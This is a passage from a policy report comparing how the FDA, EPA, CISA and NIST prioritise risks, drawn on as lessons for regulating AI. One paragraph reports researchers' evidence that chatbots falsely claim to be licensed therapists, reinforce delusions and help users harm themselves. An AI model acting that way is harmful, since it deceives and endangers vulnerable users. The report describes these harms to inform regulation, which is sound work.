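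Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how strict FDA should be. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, argued that the 510(k) route is inappropriate for these devices and that FDA should require randomised trials. She doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings on a label. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, wanted companies to deal with drift before sale, because he thinks FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth warned against prescription-only rules and rules tied to a single diagnosis, since patients often have several conditions and many already use unregulated chatbots. Jacobson's team developed Therabot, a therapy chatbot that improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial, so he has unusually direct evidence and also a stake in how FDA regulates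 these products.

The meeting did not cover the chatbots that most people use. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that it would cover only devices intended for mental health conditions, not broadly available AI tools.

### What FDA has done since

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app company's website, reports that FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 authorisations by 4 September 2026, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. FDA had cleared four psychiatric treatment programs since 2024, none of them generative. All four were 510(k)s, and some relied on a category that FDA created in 2020 for a program for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A De Novo decision can therefore affect which products reach the market years later.

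In September 2026, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device. But in June, UpDoc, whose software talks to patients between appointments, had announced that the FDA had cleared the first medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The two statements seem to conflict, but they may rest on different definitions. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* says the clearance covers a prescription tool that collects blood glucose readings and other information through conversation, then carries out insulin instructions set entirely by a physician. Because the model doesn't choose the dose, UpDoc could use the 510(k) route and avoid De Novo. Other companies can do the same by giving the AI a smaller role, which lowers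 the risk but also delays a standard for larger roles.

FDA has also relaxed its default for a few products. Under its TEMPO pilot, it may let selected companies supply digital devices without authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the device must be part of clinician-supervised care, must not pose a potentially serious risk, and must serve patients in a particular Medicare payment programme. FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety, and expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

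One participant, Limbic, offers 20-minute CBT sessions by phone with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. Limbic's therapy agents had already gone through a randomised, double-blind evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* notes that the public record doesn't show exactly which evidence FDA reviewed. Competitors and outside critics therefore can't easily tell how much evidence is enough to get into the pilot.

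The broadest proposals came in August 2026, when the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a risk scheme with two scales. One measures autonomy, from software that only informs, to software that directs someone's action, to software that acts under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer, from limited to severe.

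The scheme resembles NHTSA's risk matrix but uses autonomy in place of frequency. The FDA can judge autonomy from a product's design, so it can give a device with no recorded failures the highest risk rating, which NHTSA's matrix doesn't allow for a hazard. But autonomy doesn't reflect how many people use a product, and an advice-only chatbot with ten million users may hurt more people than an autonomous one with a thousand. Supervision may also be less effective than it looks, because people tend to trust a machine's answer. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued in November 2025 that reminding users they are talking to a machine can't overcome this bias.

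FDA is also considering a review modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through standard tests of its knowledge and safety, and the maker would then check it with real or simulated patients. FDA presented this as a competency-based approach (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says that FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Patients, providers and companies filed hundreds of comments on FDA's paper, according to Reuter (2026), *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. Separate guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments was on FDA's "under construction" list in September, with no publication date.

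### Adverse event reports

Accepting more uncertainty before sale makes sense only if FDA would find out about harm afterwards, which it does mainly through adverse event reports. A maker has 30 days to tell FDA once it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again, even if nobody got hurt, so FDA collects some of the near misses that NHTSA has declined to collect. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act quickly to prevent a serious danger to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. Doctors and patients can report problems but don't have to.

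These reports miss many events, because somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the device and file a report. Suppose a depressed patient tells a prescribed chatbot about suicidal thoughts, gets a soothing but useless reply, and attempts suicide a week later. The emergency doctor may not know that the patient used a chatbot, and a doctor who does know could reasonably blame the depression. If software that reads scans overlooks a tumour, another hospital might find the tumour two years later, and its staff may never learn that software was involved. A broken pump is easier to report because staff can see that it has stopped.

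The reports also don't include the number of patients who used the device, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of adverse events. TEMPO could provide better data. FDA suggests that participants report adverse events at regular intervals, such as every six months, and the agency should be able to find out how many patients there were because Medicare makes recurring payments for each patient's care.

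FDA could also look for failures without waiting for reports. The discussion paper suggests repeating the standard tests periodically and having clinicians review a sample of the device's outputs. With a random sample, FDA could estimate a failure rate because it would know how many outputs were reviewed, but the sample would probably miss very rare failures. At the November meeting, Jacobson suggested that developers do the continuous testing and FDA audit their process. That would suit an agency with few staff, but FDA would depend on companies to look hard for their own failures.

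### The intended-use gap

FDA's presumption against untested products applies only to medical devices. Software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which FDA judges largely from the maker's claims. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), a law firm's account of the November meeting, gives FDA's examples. An app that sends daily motivational tips is not a device. An app that teaches a daily skill to people with diagnosed anxiety may be one, but FDA would not actively regulate it because the risk is low. An app that provides therapy for a specific psychiatric disorder needs review before sale.

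A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression starts in class III and may need randomised trials to move to a lower class, while an almost identical one sold for stress and relationship problems may need no review at all. At the November meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer chatbot called Ash for those milder problems, argued that such products can stay low-risk under FDA's existing wellness policy. Zuckerman in effect answered this argument when she said that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

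General-purpose chatbots are further outside the FDA's reach, although many people use them for the same purpose. In a *JMIR Mental Health* study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. Two researchers, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. They presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and help users harm themselves, and said these systems had already been linked to real harm.

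FDA's method of ranking hazards therefore fails where exposure is probably greatest, among chatbots that make no medical claim. FDA asks the most of a company that studies its chatbot, openly states its medical purpose and puts a doctor in charge. A company that makes no medical claim has no duty to report adverse events, so the use that FDA doesn't review is also the least documented. Strict rules for prescription chatbots could even increase harm if people who can't get one use a general chatbot with fewer safeguards instead. The size of that effect depends on how much safer the prescription version is, which nobody has measured.

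Some speakers wanted FDA to widen its definition. Sneha Dave, of the patient group Generation Patient, asked it to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many teenagers and young adults use them as mental health support. If FDA classified products by how people use them, it would have to review almost every general chatbot, because people discuss their troubles with all of them. The class III default would then keep products with hundreds of millions of users off the market until their makers had finished clinical trials. FDA could instead act only against chatbots that pose as licensed therapists, since their makers or designers have arguably already made a medical claim. California has passed a law against names and branding that suggest an AI system holds such a licence, according to Orrick.

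## Chemicals: how the EPA chooses among thousands of little-tested substances

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has far more products to sort than NHTSA or the FDA. Its inventory under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, lists more than 80,000 substances. In the 2016 reporting round, the EPA counted more than 8,700 that companies made or imported in amounts of at least 25,000 pounds. Many were already on sale when the law took effect in 1977, and nobody had to prove them safe first.

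Harm from chemicals also rarely leaves a record like a crash report. A worker who develops cancer 20 years after handling a solvent can seldom show that the solvent caused it. The EPA therefore ranks chemicals mostly by their properties and by how many people are likely to come into contact with them.

### From the inventory to a rule

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and gave EPA three steps, each with a time limit.

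| Step | What EPA does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | Designates a substance high-priority or low-priority | 9 to 12 months |
| Risk evaluation | Decides whether a high-priority substance presents an unreasonable risk | 3 years, or 3.5 with an extension |
| Risk management | Writes a rule, such as a ban or a limit on some uses, if it does | 2 years, or up to 4 with extensions |

If EPA used every extension, a substance would take eight years to get from the start of prioritisation to a final rule.

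Under the U.S. Code, a substance is high-priority if it "may present an unreasonable risk", meaning that it could be harmful and that people or the environment could be exposed to it. A toxic solvent can qualify if workers could breathe it in, even if nobody has measured their exposure. One worrying use is enough for a high-priority designation, but to designate a substance low-priority, EPA needs enough information to establish that none of the uses it considers meets this test.

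EPA is not allowed to consider cost when it designates a chemical as high or low priority, but it does weigh costs later, when it writes a rule. This is reasonable because a high designation only commits EPA to a study. EPA's *Prioritization of Existing Chemicals Under TSCA* explains that a high designation does not indicate a risk, just as a low one does not indicate safety. A mistaken high designation wastes up to three and a half years of staff work and delays the study of something else, but it doesn't ban a harmless product. A high designation is also legally safer for EPA, because opponents can challenge a low one in court immediately but can't challenge a high one until EPA has issued the resulting rule.

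### The Work Plan score

Before the 2016 changes, EPA ranked chemicals with a points system. According to its methods document, *TSCA Work Plan Chemicals* (2012), staff started with existing lists of substances that cause cancer, damage nerves, harm children's development or build up in the environment, as well as substances in children's products and those that surveys had found in people, fish or drinking water. From 1,235 candidates, they removed duplicates and unsuitable substances, such as pesticides, which another law covers. They scored the remaining 345 from 1 to 3 on each of three characteristics.

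The resulting list, EPA's *TSCA Work Plan Chemicals* (2012), has the same title as the methods document. It includes methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers:

| Characteristic | How EPA scores it | Findings for methylene chloride | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Takes the worst result from any type of toxicity data | Probable human carcinogen | 3 |
| Exposure | Adds up to 3 points each for use, presence in people or the environment, and releases, then converts a total of 8 or 9 to a 3 | Wide use in consumer products, presence in drinking water and indoors, high releases | 3 |
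| Persistence and accumulation | Adds up to 3 points each for how long it lasts and how much it builds up in living things, then converts a total of 2 to a 1 | Low on both | 1 |
| Total | Ranks 7 to 9 as high | | 7 |

Methylene chloride barely ranked high. Trichloroethylene, a degreaser, scored higher, at 8, because it lasts longer in the environment. In all, EPA put 83 chemicals on its Work Plan, a list of candidates for assessment.

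Because the system adds points, a widely used chemical can score high even if its toxicity is low. The waxy alcohol 1-octadecanol scored 1 for hazard, 3 for exposure and 2 for persistence and accumulation. Its total of 6 was one point below methylene chloride's, but EPA later designated 1-octadecanol low-priority.

The first results didn't follow the scores closely either. By 2014, EPA had finished four assessments, according to its *TSCA Work Plan for Chemical Assessments* (2014). It found health risks from certain uses of trichloroethylene (8 points) and methylene chloride (7). It found no concern for antimony trioxide, which belongs to a group with the maximum 9 points, or for the fragrance ingredient HHCB (7). Four cases are too few to judge the scoring, and the antimony and HHCB assessments covered only environmental effects from particular uses.

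Chemicals that scientists have already studied also tend to get higher hazard scores. A chemical that is mild in short-term poisoning tests can score 1 even if nobody has checked whether it causes cancer, because the EPA did not adjust for gaps in the data. Each further test can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, apart from a special rule for short-term poisoning.

### Substances with blank scores

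For some candidates, EPA couldn't find enough data to give all three scores. EPA's *TSCA Work Plan* (2016) lists the 2012 scores for 344 substances, and 56 of them have at least one blank. Of these, 28 have no hazard score and 36 have no exposure score, and eight have neither. One of the eight is perfluoroheptanoic acid, one of the PFAS, which are often called "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. It scored 3 for persistence and accumulation.

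EPA put nearly all of the 56 into a separate group of "potential candidates for information gathering", so that they would not drop out just because nobody had studied them. This is better than scoring the blanks as zero, but EPA could have learned more from the scores it had. Pentachlorothiophenol scored 3 for hazard and 3 for persistence and accumulation. Since the lowest possible exposure score is 1, its total had to be at least 7, which is high. Three other substances were in the same position, and five could not have reached 7 even with a 3 in every blank. Only the other 47 could have ranked either high or lower depending on new data, so EPA could have concentrated its information gathering on them.

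EPA added pentachlorothiophenol to the Work Plan in 2014, along with nine other chemicals whose exposure scores had gone up. Companies' routine reports had shown that they were making or importing more of these chemicals and using them in more products. EPA also used the reports to remove 13 chemicals that were no longer on the market. The reports gave EPA a regular count of how much of each product was in use, which AI regulators mostly lack.

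Scoring every missing value as a 3, the worst score, would have ranked as many as 51 substances high in addition to the 83. Always assuming the worst about missing data can make the priority list too long to be useful.

### What the law does about missing data

Under the 2016 law, insufficient information counts towards high priority only when EPA has extended its deadline for collecting information during prioritisation. It can extend the deadline by up to three months to receive or evaluate test results it has ordered. If it still can't justify a low-priority designation after that, it must designate the substance high-priority. It can't use a lack of studies to justify a low-priority designation.

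In January 2017, EPA proposed applying the same default whenever information was insufficient. Some commenters called this unfair to industry or irresponsible. The final regulation, *Procedures for Prioritization of Chemicals for Risk Evaluation* (2017), kept the default only where the law requires it. EPA argued that it didn't need a general default because it could decide within the deadline.

Under the same regulation, EPA generally expects to start prioritising a substance only when it believes the necessary information is reasonably available. A substance with too little data usually doesn't enter the process, so the default that would make it high-priority is unlikely to apply. By contrast, every new device without a precedent starts in the FDA's default class.

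### Ten years of designations

The law required EPA to be evaluating at least 20 high-priority substances and to have designated at least 20 others as low-priority by late December 2019. EPA's *Prioritization Actions Under TSCA* lists 20 high-priority designations that month and 20 low-priority ones in February 2020, two months late. EPA's *Low-Priority Substances under TSCA* includes several salts of gluconic acid, a mild acid found in fruit and honey. In December 2024, EPA designated five more substances as high-priority, including vinyl chloride and acetaldehyde.

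That makes 45 designations in the ten years after Congress changed the law. At that rate, the EPA would need nearly 2,000 years to sort the 8,700 substances in large-scale use.

Evaluations have also run late. EPA had until mid-2023, including extensions, to evaluate the 20 substances designated in 2019, but it had finished only ten by mid-2026. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA is under a court order to complete the other ten by 31 December 2026. Seven of these did not yet have a draft evaluation when the firm published its update in late June.

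EPA was also behind on the newer cases. It should have published final plans for evaluating the December 2024 group within six months, but by mid-2026 it had issued only one draft plan, for vinyl chloride. It had also begun prioritising benzene, styrene and three others in December 2024, so it had to designate them by December 2025. It made no high-priority designations in 2025, according to *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a review by the practising lawyers Prero, Culleen and colleagues.

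Even a chemical with strong evidence of harm takes a long time to regulate. The EPA put methylene chloride on the Work Plan in 2012, found risks from its use in paint strippers in 2014 and issued a final rule in 2024. Companies challenged the rule, and the court had not decided the case by mid-2026.

### Why the least-studied chemicals wait

The EPA chooses chemicals that already have data partly because new tests can take too long. A standard cancer study in rats takes about two years, longer than the whole prioritisation step. If staff started with an unstudied substance, they might have to finish an evaluation with little evidence. The EPA plans to fill the gaps beforehand by searching existing studies, then asking companies for data, then using its legal powers if necessary.

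The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2018) told the EPA that its approach to choosing candidates must include plans for using its powers to require information. Under the U.S. Code, however, the EPA can order tests for prioritisation only if it needs the results to set a substance's priority, and it must then designate that priority within 90 days of receiving them.

EPA has rarely issued test orders. It had projected about 14 a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, but Prero and colleagues found that it issued none in 2025. As of mid-2026 it had issued none since October 2024, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The firm thought more were unlikely until EPA had reviewed unpublished studies that companies already hold. The deadline for companies to submit those studies has been extended several times and is now May 2027.

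Past research largely determines which chemicals the EPA works on. All ten that it has started prioritising since December 2023 came from its 2014 Work Plan, including benzene and vinyl chloride, which scientists have studied for decades. These are serious hazards, so it makes sense to deal with them early. But a company that makes an unstudied chemical has little reason to pay for tests, since the results could bring it to the EPA's attention.

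Congress strengthened this preference by requiring at least half of the chemicals under evaluation to come from the Work Plan, but it set no quota for the information-gathering group. A simple remedy would be to reserve part of the testing budget for substances with little data. Those tests could find dangerous chemicals that EPA would not otherwise have examined, though they would also find some harmless ones, which could look like a waste of money.

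### The EU's "no data, no market" rule

Under REACH, the EU chemicals law in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year generally can't sell it until the company has registered it with safety information. The law requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Regulators can therefore get basic data about a chemical before they suspect it of causing harm, and companies have registered more than 20,000 substances. However, tonnage is a poor guide to danger, so a very toxic chemical made in small amounts may come with little data. Companies also write the registrations themselves, and some leave gaps or use weak arguments to avoid testing, so officials still have to choose which registrations to check first.

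### New chemicals with no tests

In the United States, a company can ask to sell a new chemical without having tested it. It must notify EPA before manufacture and submit the data it has, and EPA has 90 days to review the notice. If EPA finds that the information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation", in the words of the U.S. Code, or that the substance may present an unreasonable risk, EPA must issue an order restricting the substance. It can also require tests. Many new chemicals come with few or no toxicity studies, so EPA staff have to estimate the danger in other ways.

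The EPA's chemists often start by comparing a chemical with similar ones that have been tested. Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent, and two tested solvents in the same family have slightly shorter and slightly longer molecules. Rats tolerated 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day of the shorter one without harm, and 60 of the longer one. To be cautious, the EPA uses 60 for the new solvent. It estimates that workers would absorb 2 milligrams per kilogram a day, which is 30 times less. Regulators commonly want exposure to be 100 times lower than the dose rats tolerated, allowing a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people. The EPA could therefore order protective equipment that cuts workers' exposure to 0.6 milligrams per kilogram a day.

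The estimate depends on choosing the right comparison chemical. Methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, but methanol can blind people at doses where ethanol only makes them drunk.

EPA also groups chemicals into categories with known concerns. For example, a new diisocyanate raises concern about asthma because others in that category cause it. The law lets EPA group chemicals by similar structure, properties, use or route into the body, but not solely because they are new. In December 2024, EPA barred all PFAS from two exemptions that let companies avoid a full review of a new chemical.

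Testing a few chemicals in a category can give information about the rest. In its 2021 strategy for PFAS, EPA picked 24 substances for a first phase of testing. Prero and colleagues report that EPA has issued test orders for only a handful, including two that weren't on the original list but may represent their subgroups better.

Computer models make similar comparisons using numbers. A model might use fish toxicity results for a class of chemicals to estimate how toxicity changes with fat solubility, then predict the toxicity of an untested chemical in that class. The EPA used models to fill gaps in the Work Plan's data on persistence and accumulation. Predictions are less reliable for chemicals unlike those the model was fitted to.

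Laboratories can also expose cells to a chemical and check whether it damages DNA or acts on hormone receptors. These tests are faster than animal studies, but they can miss effects that involve several organs, as when the liver turns a harmless substance into a toxic one. Alternatives to new animal tests include cell tests and computer models, and the EPA added 13 methods to its list of these alternatives in June 2026.

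When the evidence is this thin, EPA usually imposes restrictions. In fiscal year 2025, 84% of its decisions on new chemicals led to some form of regulation. In the first half of 2026, it found only 11 new chemicals unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. Beveridge & Diamond count 571 submissions waiting on 1 June 2026, and reviews often take much longer than 90 days. Companies can keep selling older chemicals with equally little data. Treating new chemicals more strictly protects people from dangerous new products, but it can also delay safer replacements for dangerous old ones.

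### Judging an AI model from similar ones

An AI regulator could use some of the same methods. Suppose a company trains an existing model further and wants to release the result as a new product. Testers have already found that the original model gives useful help with making a toxic gas. The regulator could presume that the new model does too, and restrict its release until the company's tests show otherwise. Many AI products are modified versions of a few large models, so one careful set of tests could inform decisions about many products.

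Categories could also work if regulators based them on something relevant to harm, such as whether a model can operate other software without a person approving each step. Models with that ability can cause similar kinds of harm. "New models" would be a poor category, for the same reason that Congress ruled out a category of new chemicals.

EPA's rules on significant new uses require companies to notify the agency before using a chemical in a way it hasn't reviewed. A regulator that had reviewed a chatbot could similarly require its maker to give notice before connecting the chatbot to bank accounts or laboratory equipment.

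The comparison with chemicals has limits. A molecule's properties depend largely on its structure, which other chemists can identify. An AI model's general design and size reveal much less about what it can do, because that also depends on its training data and later training, which companies often keep secret. Two models with nearly the same design can therefore differ in ways outsiders can't predict.

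The new solvent in the earlier example also lay between two tested ones, whereas the most advanced AI models are usually more capable than all earlier ones. Results from older models are therefore more useful as a minimum estimate of what a new one can do. A regulator that treated them as a maximum would underestimate the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities. Developers can also update a model after release, but a molecule stays the same.

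Finally, chemists can check their predictions against measurements from thousands of tested substances. Nobody has comparable records of severe harm from AI models, so a regulator couldn't yet show that models with similar features cause similar amounts of harm. The regulator could check a narrower prediction by estimating a new model's score on a dangerous-capability test from the scores of similar models, then running the test.

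## Software flaws: how CISA and NIST decide what to handle first

Researchers and companies publish new software flaws faster than government staff can analyse them, and attackers use only a few. Two US agencies help others identify the flaws that attackers use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and can order federal agencies to fix their systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and runs the main public database of flaws. Neither agency uses its rankings to order software makers to do anything.

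### The catalogue

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, or *exploit*. When someone reports a flaw, an authorised organisation, often the software's maker, gives it a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. NIST copies the record into its National Vulnerability Database, usually within an hour. Its analysts then add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams use the list to work out whether they have the faulty software.

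By December 2024, the catalogue held about 260,000 flaws. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), cites research that found evidence of exploitation for only about 5% of flaws. Companies fix only about 16% of their flaws each month because they have to test each patch with the rest of their software. That would be enough to cover the exploited flaws, but companies can't easily tell which ones those are.

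### One flaw, four rankings

Suppose a benefits agency exchanges claimants' records through a file-transfer program on the internet. A researcher finds that anyone can take over the server without logging in. The program's maker releases a patch, the flaw gets a CVE number, and nobody has reported an attack.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easy an attack would be and how much damage it would do. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, an analyst picks a setting for each feature of the flaw, and each setting has a fixed number. For example, an attack on a server might work over the internet (0.85) and need no special conditions (0.77), no login (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85). If it would also expose all the data and let the attacker change them and shut the server down, each of those three effects counts as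 0.56.

Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Damage = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, or "critical". If the attacker first needed an administrator's password, the score would be 7.2, or "high". None of these settings depends on whether anyone has used the flaw, so attacks would not change the score.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw only if there is evidence of exploitation, it has a CVE number, a patch or workaround is available, and it is relevant to federal systems or critical infrastructure. The file-transfer flaw meets every condition except the first, so it isn't on the list. Flaws typically stay on the list permanently. Attackers may have exploited an unlisted flaw without CISA having confirmed it.

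The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw in the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model is trained on attacks that a few security companies detected on their customers' networks, and it updates every score daily. The developers left past exploitation out of the model's inputs because including it made the model worse at spotting flaws that attackers had not yet used. If the file-transfer flaw scored 5%, an attack using it would therefore not raise the score by itself. FIRST, the association of security teams that runs EPSS, tells users who have evidence of exploitation to rely on that instead of the score.

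Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, is a decision tree. In CISA's version, staff work through four questions:

- Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
- How badly would an attack affect the organisation's essential work and the public?

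The answers lead to "track" (fix the flaw on the normal schedule), "track*" (watch it more closely), "attend" (involve supervisors and fix it sooner) or "act" (involve leadership and fix it as soon as possible). The benefits agency would rate the flaw "attend" before any attack, because an attacker could automate the takeover and people could miss payments. A museum that uses the same program to share press photographs would rate it only "track".

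| Method | Before any known attack | After CISA confirms an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.8, critical | 9.8, critical |
| KEV | Not listed | Listed |
| EPSS | 5% | Still about 5%, unless other inputs change |
| SSVC, benefits agency | Attend | Act |
| SSVC, museum | Track | Attend |

### The chance that someone has already exploited a flaw

EPSS looks ahead 30 days, and KEV covers only exploitation that CISA has confirmed. Mell and Spring proposed a formula for the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw, which they call LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". The formula divides the time since the flaw got its first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score at the start of each one, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. The chance of no exploitation in a window is 1 minus its score, and multiplying these gives the chance of no exploitation in any window. Subtracting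 the result from 1 gives the formula:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the file-transfer flaw scores 5% in each of twelve 30-day windows, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, that it was exploited within the year. When the last window is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces its score in proportion, so a 15-day window would count as 2.5%.

The result is a minimum because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. One attack shows that a flaw is useful and reachable, and attackers tend to reuse tools that work. For example, a 2023 flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for WordPress websites, never had an EPSS score above 16% in any window, but its LEV was 70% after 20 windows.

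The formula also compounds errors. If the true monthly chance for the file-transfer flaw were 2.5% instead of 5%, the formula would give 26%, which is below the supposed minimum. Mell and Spring acknowledge that EPSS could rank flaws in the right order but put all the probabilities too high. They say LEV's margin of error is unknown because there are no public data to test it on.

Organisations can combine the methods by using the highest of the EPSS score, the LEV probability and, if the flaw is on the KEV list, 100%. The file-transfer flaw would be rated 46% after a year without a confirmed attack and 100% once CISA listed it.

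### How well the methods predict exploitation

FIRST compared CVSS with the third version of EPSS in October 2023, using about 139,000 flaws. Over the next 30 days, its data partners saw attackers try to exploit 3,852 of them.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that were exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
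| Fix every flaw with an EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

About 2.8% of flaws picked at random would have been exploited, so CVSS was only slightly better than chance at identifying exploited flaws. It covered most of them mainly because it flagged more than half the catalogue. EPSS required less than a twentieth as much work as CVSS, but it missed 1,417 exploited flaws. FIRST was testing its own system, using the kind of detection data it trains the model on, and has since released a newer version.

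EPSS also counts failed attempts. An old flaw that everyone has patched can score high because criminals scan the whole internet for it, even if the scans do no damage. And attackers may use a flaw in ways that the security companies' sensors can't detect, so that neither the model nor the test would count it.

KEV is reliable about the flaws it lists but omits many other exploited flaws. In December 2024 it had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of the catalogue, while researchers had seen 5% exploited. Part of this gap is deliberate because CISA leaves out products that don't matter to the government or critical infrastructure. Mell and Spring also found several hundred flaws with LEV probabilities close to 100%, many of which were missing from the KEV lists they tested.

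LEV can't replace KEV either. Even a list of all flaws with an LEV above 10% included at most 60% of the flaws in KEV. There are so many low-probability flaws that attackers exploit a good number of them, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

SSVC makes no numerical prediction, so it can't be scored in the same way. One of its inputs is whether exploitation has already happened, and it is meant to help an organisation decide how to respond. A fair test would compare the damage at organisations that used it with the damage at similar ones that didn't.

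All of these methods can come too late, because most defenders can't rank a flaw until its CVE record is published. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own, broader list of exploited flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 23% of the flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record came out.

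### NIST stops analysing every flaw

For years, NIST tried to analyse every flaw in the catalogue. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog began to build up in early 2024. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were almost a third higher than a year before, according to NIST (2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

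Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws:

- flaws on CISA's KEV list, which it aims to analyse within a day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it, including operating systems and programs that control who can log in

NIST still lists all other flaws, but labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't plan to analyse them soon. It also moved all unanalysed flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category, which it may return to if it has time. None of these were on the KEV list, because NIST had always analysed flaws on that list first.

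NIST also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitting organisation has already scored. This avoids duplicate work, but the submitter is often the software's maker, which may prefer a low score. NIST re-examines a flaw after an update only if it learns that the change materially affects its analysis.

Under the new default rule, a severe flaw outside the three groups can wait indefinitely. Suppose a program that dentists use to store patient records has a flaw rated 9.8, and no federal agency uses the program. NIST won't schedule the flaw for analysis unless it gets onto the KEV list or the program counts as critical software. Dental practices might have no official list of affected versions and might not realise that they need to patch. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and lets anyone request an analysis by email, but a dental practice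 would have to know about the flaw to ask.

The change puts the work where it will probably do the most good, because attackers use few flaws. But choosing by federal use and known exploitation favours large, well-monitored systems. NIST could also check a small random sample of the unscheduled flaws each month to estimate how many serious ones its criteria miss.

### Flaws found by AI

The growth has since sped up. The number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). AI systems have become good at reading code, so researchers and software makers can use them to find flaws that people had overlooked for years.

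Flaws found by AI also tend to be more serious. Google found that 50% of the flaws it thought AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning software in general, so the figure is a poor guide to the flaws AI would find elsewhere.

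So far, attackers haven't used flaws found with AI more often than others. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed as exploited, about the same rate as for all flaws in the period. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, and it may rise, since attackers have had little time to use recent discoveries. Anthropic, an AI company, reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, in which its models search software for flaws. Only 126 of these findings had become published CVE records by July, and attackers had used one. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the analysis, concluded that AI is currently more likely to help defenders than attackers.

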